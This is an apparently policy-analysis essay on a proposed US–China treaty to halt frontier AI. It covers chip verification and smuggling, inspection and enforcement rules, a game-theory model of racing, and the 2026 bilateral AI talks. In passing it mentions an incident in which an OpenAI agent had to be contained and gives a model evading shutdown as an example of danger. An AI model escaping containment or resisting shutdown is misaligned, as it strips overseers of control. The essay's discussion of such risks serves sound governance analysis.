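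To check the ban on research, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do the banned work and track where they were employed. Auditors from both countries would also work inside high-risk organisations. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, is a gentler precedent. It gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

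The number of people to watch may be manageable. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model. But inspectors might never notice a few researchers developing a new method on ordinary computers. Scher calls the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

### Chip smuggling and the Nvidia hearing

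The United States already tries to control where AI chips go, but it has not succeeded. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimated a year earlier that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

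*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang thought the chips went astray after Nvidia sold them to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. He said that identifying the end users was "a real problem for the world". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

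Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that the US government is investigating. Huang said he learned of an investigation in 2024, and that Nvidia later found out Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A treaty inspector would have a right of access that Nvidia apparently lacked.

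Finding a chip does not reveal who is using it, because a chip at the location given in its export licence may be used over the internet from another country. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

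Three days before the hearing, Nvidia said that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location partly from how long its signals take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The principle is simple:

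maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is probably no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. China would be especially wary, since its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in its chips.

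Congress may require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, such as inspections, declarations by companies or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet it, though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). On the day of the hearing, Tim Scott backed chip export measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

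*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March mentions only "periodic" inspections. It argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can prepare. The bill would also give officials up to a year to introduce the location checks. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about surprise is sound, and the treaty draft handles it better by keeping inspectors on site.

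The smuggling shows that a seller cannot reliably track chips through a chain of intermediaries. It is weaker evidence that a treaty would fail, because the United States now tries to keep chips out of China without the Chinese government's help. A treaty would require Beijing to find and register the smuggled chips. American officials would still have trouble checking that register, since sales records would show those chips in other countries.

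### Other gaps

The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models would be hard to enforce where developers have published the weights. At the speeds in the table, 16 H100s could do that much training in about ten weeks, and a cluster that small would not have to be registered. The same chips would need two years to reach the higher limit on new models.

Better algorithms would widen all these gaps by allowing the same work to be done on smaller clusters, which are the hardest for governments to detect.

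### After a suspected violation

If satellite images led the United States to suspect a secret data centre in a third country, it would ask that country's government for an explanation. The government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it.

If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States could request a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of an undeclared site. Once the treaty's council approved the request, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search anyone who left. The process could take about a week, fast enough to interrupt most large training runs. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

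The council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree to each inspection, so either could block inspections of its own suspicious sites. The If Anyone Builds It draft avoids this by requiring only a majority of its 15-member council. Inspections are even harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop them. Yet no country requested an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a strong right to inspect is of little use if governments are reluctant to make accusations.

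After finding a violation, the council could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up its chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it could recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A government that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not occupy territory or try to change the regime.

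However, a government could attack without the council's permission, and the council would review the attack afterwards. If the United States suspected China, China could block the inspection that might settle the facts but could not veto an American strike. The drafters could reduce this danger by allowing challenge inspections without the accused country's consent.

### States outside the agreement

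Scher and colleagues think that even a joint American and Chinese halt would last only a couple of years if other countries were free to catch up. To prevent this, they mainly propose that members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but a government that wanted its own chips would have a strong reason to join.

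Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The drafters suggest a similar agreement for AI.

Some governments might refuse to join because they want to build superintelligence themselves. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that no government that understood the danger would do this, because its members would die along with everyone else. It concedes that a leader might accept a 5 per cent chance of extinction for a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power, but argues that the real odds are far worse.

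Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent. Those odds are quite close to ones that some leaders might accept. The treaty therefore cannot rely on fear of extinction to make every country comply, and it would need export controls and sanctions even if most governments were convinced of the risk.

### Whether enforcement could start a war

Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons to enforce the treaty could itself cause a catastrophe. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that saving the human race would justify limited military action, or even a war if the other country chose to escalate. It says that making the threat clear in advance would help avoid miscalculation, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

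Iran had no nuclear weapons but still retaliated with missiles against Israel and an American base in Qatar. The fighting ended after 12 days. A strike on China or Russia, which do have nuclear weapons, would be far more dangerous. The draft calls on members not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a government under attack would probably not consider the strike justified, and a country outside the treaty would have made no such commitment.

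The legal argument is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far a state may go in self-defence before an attack occurs.

Governments could also attack by mistake. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, but they found no stockpiles. A suspicious building full of computers would be at least as easy to misread. Supporters can answer that an unrestrained race towards superintelligence might provoke a war too, and that inspections would reduce mistakes. This is a good argument for inspections, but a much less convincing one for threatening a nuclear power. Between the United States and China, the treaty would have to depend mainly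 on both countries wanting to keep it.

### Whether enforcement would concentrate power

Max Hodak's warning about an "exhaustive surveillance state" applies more to some parts of the plan than to others. Counting chips in data centres would barely affect ordinary people. Tracking researchers' jobs and interviewing them about their work would be far more intrusive, and a government could use the same powers against its critics.

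Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the system but believe the present course is worse. They argue that if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting officials' powers, sharing control among countries and making the system transparent.

This reply works only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and obey its makers. Someone who doubted either point would see the plan as a definite increase in state power to protect against a hypothetical one. The plan would also concentrate power in the United States and China, which would control the council and receive everything the technical body learned, unfiltered. Other countries would be opening their data centres to the two governments that could gain the most from what was inside.

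### Comparison with nuclear and chemical inspections

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Little; many ingredients have ordinary uses | Advanced chips |
| What is easy to see | Reactors and large enrichment plants | Large stockpiles and production plants | Large data centres and chip factories |
| What is hard to see | Small hidden enrichment plants | Small batches | Small clusters, research and copies of models |
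| Who owns most of it | Governments | Governments own the weapons, companies the ingredients | Companies |

AI is more like nuclear weapons than chemical ones because it depends on something scarce, namely chips. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so large-scale inspection is possible. Nuclear material is easier for inspectors to detect because it leaves radioactive traces. But AI chips usually last only a few years, compared with thousands for plutonium, so a hidden stockpile would lose its value unless someone kept adding to it.

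Nuclear and chemical inspectors have missed serious cheating. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA regularly visited. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but international investigators concluded that it used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Both treaties remain in force, and most countries still keep to them.

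Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for Ronald Reagan, thought verification had to reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond, but did not have to catch every violation. By that standard, the size of a secret AI cluster matters a great deal. At the speeds in the table, doing as much training as Grok 4 received would take about 16 years with 1,000 H100s, about 19 months with 10,000, and about two months with 100,000. A cheat who only matched Grok 4 would gain little, because the draft leaves existing models in use.

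Inspectors could therefore miss many small clusters without serious risk, but they would have to find nearly all the large ones, which are the easiest to detect. This margin for error would shrink if the research ban failed. If efficiency tripled each year, a cluster of 1,000 chips that started work three years later would need about seven months instead of 16 years.

One undetected AI project could also do more harm than a hidden nuclear bomb. Other countries can deter North Korea from using its nuclear weapons, and it could still give them up. If supporters of a treaty are right, nobody could deter an uncontrolled superintelligence or undo its creation. A country that secretly built one would endanger itself too, so leaders who believe this would have a reason not to cheat that builders of nuclear weapons never had.

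## Whether the United States and China would agree

Nobody can safely force a nuclear power to obey a treaty, so a halt would last only if the United States and China both preferred keeping it to breaking it. A simple game-theory model, with made-up numbers, illustrates when they would.

### The race as a game

Suppose that each country either halts or races. If both halt, each scores 0. Winning the race is worth 10, losing it is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both. Racing ends in catastrophe with probability q, whether one country races or both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. A country can then expect:

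| What happens | Expected score | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 10(1 − q) − 100q | 4.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Both race | −100q | −5 | −10 | −20 |
| It halts while the other races | −10(1 − q) − 100q | −14.5 | −19 | −28 |

Racing alone beats a joint halt only when 10(1 − q) − 100q is above zero, which means q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

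At 5 per cent, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4.5 instead of 0 if the other halts, and −5 instead of −14.5 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and expect −5 each, although each would get 0 if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone cannot solve it, because each country would gain by cheating even if it were sure the other would comply. A treaty would have to penalise cheating by more than the 4.5 a country gains from it.

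At 10 per cent, a country that knew its rival had halted would want to halt too, since racing alone now brings −1. But if the rival races, racing is still better, because it brings −10 instead of −19. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which both countries halt and one in which both race. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each country is willing to halt as long as it is confident that the other will.

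The confidence it needs depends on the risk. If p is the probability that the other country halts, halting is the better choice when

p > (1 − q) ÷ 10q

A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival would comply. At a risk of 20 per cent it would need to be 40 per cent sure, and at 50 per cent only 10 per cent sure. Evidence of danger can therefore partly make up for weak inspections. A government that saw the risk as barely above the threshold would want almost perfect verification, and many of the tools for that do not exist yet.

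Each government also has to know what the other believes. If American officials put the risk at 20 per cent but thought Chinese officials put it at 3 per cent, they would expect China to race and would race themselves. A private study in Washington would not change that, but a joint assessment might, because each side would see the other accept the result.

### What the game leaves out

The 9 per cent threshold comes entirely from the chosen scores, so two governments could agree on the risk and still disagree about whether to race. If winning scores W and a catastrophe scores −C, racing alone beats a joint halt when q is below W ÷ (W + C). A leader who expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might score winning at 50, which would raise the threshold to 33 per cent. One who thought a catastrophe ten times worse than the game assumes would have a threshold of about 1 per cent.

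The two countries may also disagree about who is winning. Suppose American officials think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning. Racing against China is then worth 6(1 − q) − 100q to them, which is better than a joint halt when q is below about 5.7 per cent. A country that expects to lose would prefer a joint halt at any level of risk. A country that expects to win therefore has to see a higher risk of catastrophe before it will agree to stop.

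The assumption that a second country racing adds no danger is doubtful, because competition gives developers a reason to skip safety work. If one country racing alone carried a 10 per cent risk and two racing carried more than 19 per cent, each would do better to halt even if the other kept going. That result depends on one side's halt making the other more careful.

The game is played once, whereas a treaty would run for years. If inspectors quickly caught one country cheating, the other could start racing again, and the cheater's temporary gain of 4.5 would turn into the −5 of an ordinary race, so verification can help even below the threshold. On the other hand, a real halt would delay medicines and reduce growth, so its score should be below 0. Governments also do not act as single players. American companies race one another, armies keep secrets from civilian officials, and a third country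 could take the lead.

### Official talks before September 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The talks made no meaningful progress, and more than two years passed before the next ones.

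Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither country gains much by letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war. It included no means of verification and did not slow the development of any model.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president in nine years. Shortly before, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After the visit, the Chinese government announced that the two countries would begin an AI dialogue, but it gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when the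 Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed the summit in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) were more positive. They thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries, and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

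### What each government said it wanted

In July, Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with a speech that made AI safety one of its four main themes. He asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also promoted openness, which most listeners took to mean models whose weights anyone can download. A government could do all of this while its companies trained ever larger models, so the speech is not an offer to halt. It does show that control of AI is now discussed at the highest level of the Chinese government.

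China Central Television, the state broadcaster, then published two conditions for talks in a social media post. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes a translation:

- The two sides should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition".
- If the United States wants to discuss rules, it must first show that they work equally well on its own companies. It should investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before it asks China to restrict models or disclose risks.

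Many observers treated the post as a signal of Beijing's terms, although a broadcaster's post does not bind the government. The first condition suits a narrow agreement about loss of control. It would also let China refuse a general cap on training compute by calling it a way to hold back a competitor.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models starting in January 2028. The US government had also restricted its own companies' models more than Chinese ones. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, while its framework for reviewing new models exempted Chinese open-weight models.

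This reading is generous. The audits are more than a year away, and individual states are running the investigations. The administration had kept its framework secret, so Chinese officials could not use it to check that American companies face real limits.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reasoning fits an assurance problem, in which the United States has to race because China will. If that is his real reason, a credible Chinese offer to halt should change his mind. But the Center for American Progress notes that the American position might stay the same whatever China did.

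There is little public evidence for Bessent's prediction. Neither Xi's speech nor the television post says whether China would accept a mutual halt. Krueger had complained in April that the US government had never proposed one. Trump's reasoning also differs from Bessent's. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If staying ahead is his main goal, he has a reason to keep racing even if China would stop.

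### The September talks and Xi's visit to Washington

The AI dialogue planned for September took place, despite an earlier report that it would not. It was part of a round of trade talks in the United States between Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

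The ministry's spokesman listed tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council among the subjects of the wider talks. He said nothing about AI except that the dialogue had happened. Putting AI under the trade mechanism gives it a regular place on the agenda and senior officials to lead the discussions. But those officials work mainly on tariffs and market access, which could tempt either side to exchange concessions on AI safety for concessions on trade.

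Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. In Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official Chinese account of the White House talks on 24 September, he told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should play to its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. According to the same account, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

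The visit produced two agreements on AI, which Xinhua announced in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The governments would hold a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither agreement limits what a company may build.

The two governments published separate texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue", while the American text uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed it. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it.

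The new name could confuse anyone who wants a treaty. Trump told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and he probably meant AI in general. An American official who used the word the same way would hear a demand to "ban superintelligence" as a demand to ban all AI. Negotiators would need to define what the treaty covers without relying on the word.

Four days after the White House talks, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). He also said that global rules for AI should centre on the United Nations.

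### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected officials in the next stage to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would also create a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

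On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The same day, journalists asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that governments should not divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive groups, according to Jiemian's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

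Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack.

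In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. Xi's statement is broader than Bessent's version but commits China to less. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

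The incident channel was just as vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December there was no public sign that a separate November round of the dialogue had taken place, although the governments may be counting the discussion in Shenzhen as that round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where unfinished business on tariffs will compete for their time.

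### Chips

Export controls are the oldest dispute standing between these talks and a treaty. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy, with a licence, is the H200, a step below Nvidia's best. Bessent said in November that they had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind.

A halt would preserve that gap. The draft by Scher and colleagues would even restrict research on better AI chips, so China would have to stop improving its chips while they were still inferior. Chinese negotiators would almost certainly ask for something in return, most obviously access to American chips, which their predecessors wanted in Geneva.

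Singer thinks the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain to end the competition is neither realistic nor desirable. There is good reason for caution, since a safety promise is hard to check and could easily be withdrawn after the chips were delivered, when it would be hard to get them back. But a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would also trade chips for safety, because it would let members buy chips that inspectors monitor and would normally bar sales to non-members. If Washington refuses every such bargain, it gives up the main thing it could offer Beijing in return for accepting inspections.

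China's weaker position could also help, because in the game a country that expects to lose always prefers a joint halt. But Chinese leaders may not expect to lose, since Chinese open-weight models have recently come close to the best American ones.

### Copied models and open weights

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July with its weights open to anyone, did the most of any model to change American minds about Chinese progress. White House officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

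Distillation can weaken the incentive to race, though neither government mentions this. Winning is worth less if a follower can cheaply copy most of what the leader builds. In the game, cutting the value of winning from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold for a joint halt from about 9 per cent to just under 5. American companies could respond by hiding their best models, which would restore the value of winning and make the models harder for inspectors to monitor.

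Open weights pose a more direct problem for a treaty, because a rule on dangerous capabilities would have to apply before release. Open models are central to China's strategy for spreading its technology abroad, and such a rule would limit that strategy. Some experts nevertheless read Xi's July remarks on control as a hint that Beijing might restrict open models if they caused security problems. The Trump administration has also considered acting against Chinese open models, but American technology companies objected.

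Each side also suspects the other's products. The Chinese government added what it described as a backdoor in Claude to a database of software flaws, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. The United States has restricted Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, worries that these reprisals could undermine the dialogue that both governments have just restarted.

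Xiao argues for cooperation by citing the Hugging Face incident, in which an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped people contain OpenAI's agent. The incident shows that one country's AI can be useful against the other's failures, but it does not settle whether open models make the world safer overall, because attackers can use them too.

### Military uses and Taiwan

Each government has military reasons to exempt some of its AI from any halt. An agreement that humans will approve major attacks is easier to reach, because both sides can keep building better weapons. But it is very hard to verify, since an outside inspector cannot tell whether an officer considered a machine's advice or approved it without thinking.

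Accidents are a stronger reason for the two militaries to talk. Xiao describes how a false warning or an unintended cyberattack by an AI system could look deliberate to the other side. Officials would have little time to find out what had happened, and might retaliate for something nobody had ordered. Chinese and American interests are very close here, because neither country would gain from a war started by a software error.

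An unrelated dispute could still halt talks about AI. Xi raised both Taiwan and AI with Trump in September and November, and in Shenzhen he warned that mishandling Taiwan could cause serious trouble in the relationship. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If China suspended an AI treaty for the same reason, inspections might stop just when each side most feared the other.

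### Smaller steps

Few people close to the governments expect a halt soon, so most practical proposals are for measures that would make later agreements easier. The Center for American Progress published five such proposals before the September talks. The table compares them with what the governments had made public by early December.

| Proposal | What had happened |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | The governments agreed on an incident channel but published no operating rules |
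| A definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development | No definition announced |
| A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general AI dialogue, with no announced group on pacing |
| A declaration that both countries will publish their research on alignment and control | None announced; Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices |
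| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control and pacing | Separate accounts of their meetings |

The governments therefore took up the easiest proposal and part of another. A channel could help in a crisis only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel has a further weakness, since a company may learn of an incident long before its government does. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap" because the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the power to act. Xiao proposes first naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, then building a fuller crisis system.

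The definition would help a treaty more than the channel would. It would have to specify which discoveries, such as a model evading shutdown, are serious enough for both countries to slow down. Agreeing on these would bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together, as the game requires. Agreement won't be easy, because Chinese officials and experts use "loss of control" in many different senses, as researcher Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has observed.

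Sharing evidence could help where the two countries can't agree on definitions. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks Americans could influence China a great deal by honestly showing what they are seeing and how they are responding. The Center for American Progress suggests opening talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and letting Chinese officials ask questions. It reasons that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos would threaten its rule. Chinese leaders probably worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about their own companies doing so. If so, a frank briefing might persuade them that the danger is real, but it might also confirm their view that the United States should be the one to stop.

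The proposal to publish safety research rests on the claim that a better way to control AI gives nobody a lasting advantage, while keeping it secret makes an accident elsewhere more likely. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people use around the world. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, so officials would have to decide case by case what to share.

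Singer prefers to start with testing. Officials and company experts could compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. They would not reveal the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that goes into a model. Singer thinks such talks have a better chance than in 2024 because China now does more of this work itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's. Similar results from separate tests are a reasonable start on a shared assessment of risk.

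Xiao also favours a joint technical working group on testing, incident reporting and responsible release, but sees preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI as the most promising area for early cooperation. The two governments could name critical infrastructure that is off limits and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber operations. Protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change may be the least sensitive subjects. These are sensible choices for building trust, and they resemble the "safe zones" that Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, proposed at the Capitol, but they are also the subjects that have the least to do with a halt.

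Xiao criticises both governments. Washington asks to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and treats Chinese AI as a threat. Beijing asks for technical talks but has not published a clear agenda of its own, so the Americans have shaped most of the discussion. Xiao advised both to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting. Ten weeks later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. The summit still went ahead, which suggests the dialogue can survive some hostility, at least while neither country has to give up anything important.

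A working group on pacing would be a harder test, because its members would have to discuss slowing their own countries' companies. American officials could use it to ask Chinese officials directly whether China would pause if the United States did, and on what conditions.

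## How a binding agreement could be made quickly

If Trump and Xi agreed to halt frontier AI, their governments could in principle turn the decision into binding law within three months. Governments have worked that fast before, but only on agreements that required them to give up little. A halt with inspectors would probably take more than a year, so its supporters also need ways to restrain AI development while diplomats negotiate.

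### From political decision to binding law

A treaty normally goes through five steps:

1. **Mandate.** Leaders tell their diplomats to negotiate, or a conference of states agrees to open talks.
2. **Negotiation.** The diplomats agree on a text.
3. **Signature.** A government that signs shows that it intends to join. It must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but most of the rules do not bind it yet.
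4. **Ratification.** Each government obtains the approval its own law requires, then formally consents.
5. **Entry into force.** The treaty takes effect once a set number of states, or certain named states, have ratified it.

Many proposals never get past the first step. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 on the subject, yet a Geneva conference that month ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Legal AF notes in *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE* (2026). The Geneva talks require consensus, so a few countries can stop them.

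Two leaders could give a mandate for an AI treaty in an afternoon. But Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that Trump used his September speech to the General Assembly to reject any international scheme to govern AI. The speed of the later steps hardly matters until he or a successor changes course.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. It usually meets every two months and would be very unlikely to reject a treaty Xi had signed. American approval is much less certain.

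### Three ways for the United States to join

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present approve, which means 67 votes if everyone attends. The Democrats' new majority is far smaller than that, so a treaty would need many Republican votes.

Congress can also approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law. Lawyers call this kind of agreement a congressional-executive agreement. The law needs a simple majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes to end debate. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate 61 to 38 in 1993, too few votes to approve a treaty.

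This route has an arms control precedent that looks a lot like a halt. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to freeze the number of their countries' long-range missile launchers for five years. Both houses of Congress approved the deal, and it took effect that October.

The president can make some agreements alone. These executive agreements are the fastest route because they can take effect the day they are signed, but one would be a weak basis for a halt. A 1961 law, as amended, bars the president from limiting American "armaments" in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress, and nobody has settled whether "armaments" includes AI chips or models. The president would also have limited power over AI companies, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a president generally cannot turn an international obligation into domestic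 law without Congress. Export controls would give him some leverage, as they did over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Executive agreements are also easy to abandon. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. But Senate approval offers less protection than it seems to. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 with six months' notice and without asking the Senate. In 1979 the Supreme Court had declined to decide whether a president may end a treaty alone.

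If Congress made unlicensed training runs a crime, the ban could stay in force until Congress repealed it, even if a president withdrew from the international agreement. The United States would need such a law anyway, because companies train the models. A congressional-executive agreement is the best route for a halt because one bill could both approve the agreement and enact the ban. A treaty would need the votes of 67 senators and then a separate law, which can come late. Congress did not pass the law applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies until October 1998, 18 months after the treaty took effect.

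### How long earlier treaties took

| Agreement | Talks began | Open for signature | In force | Time from talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 15 July 1963 (final round) | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 87 days |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 98 days |
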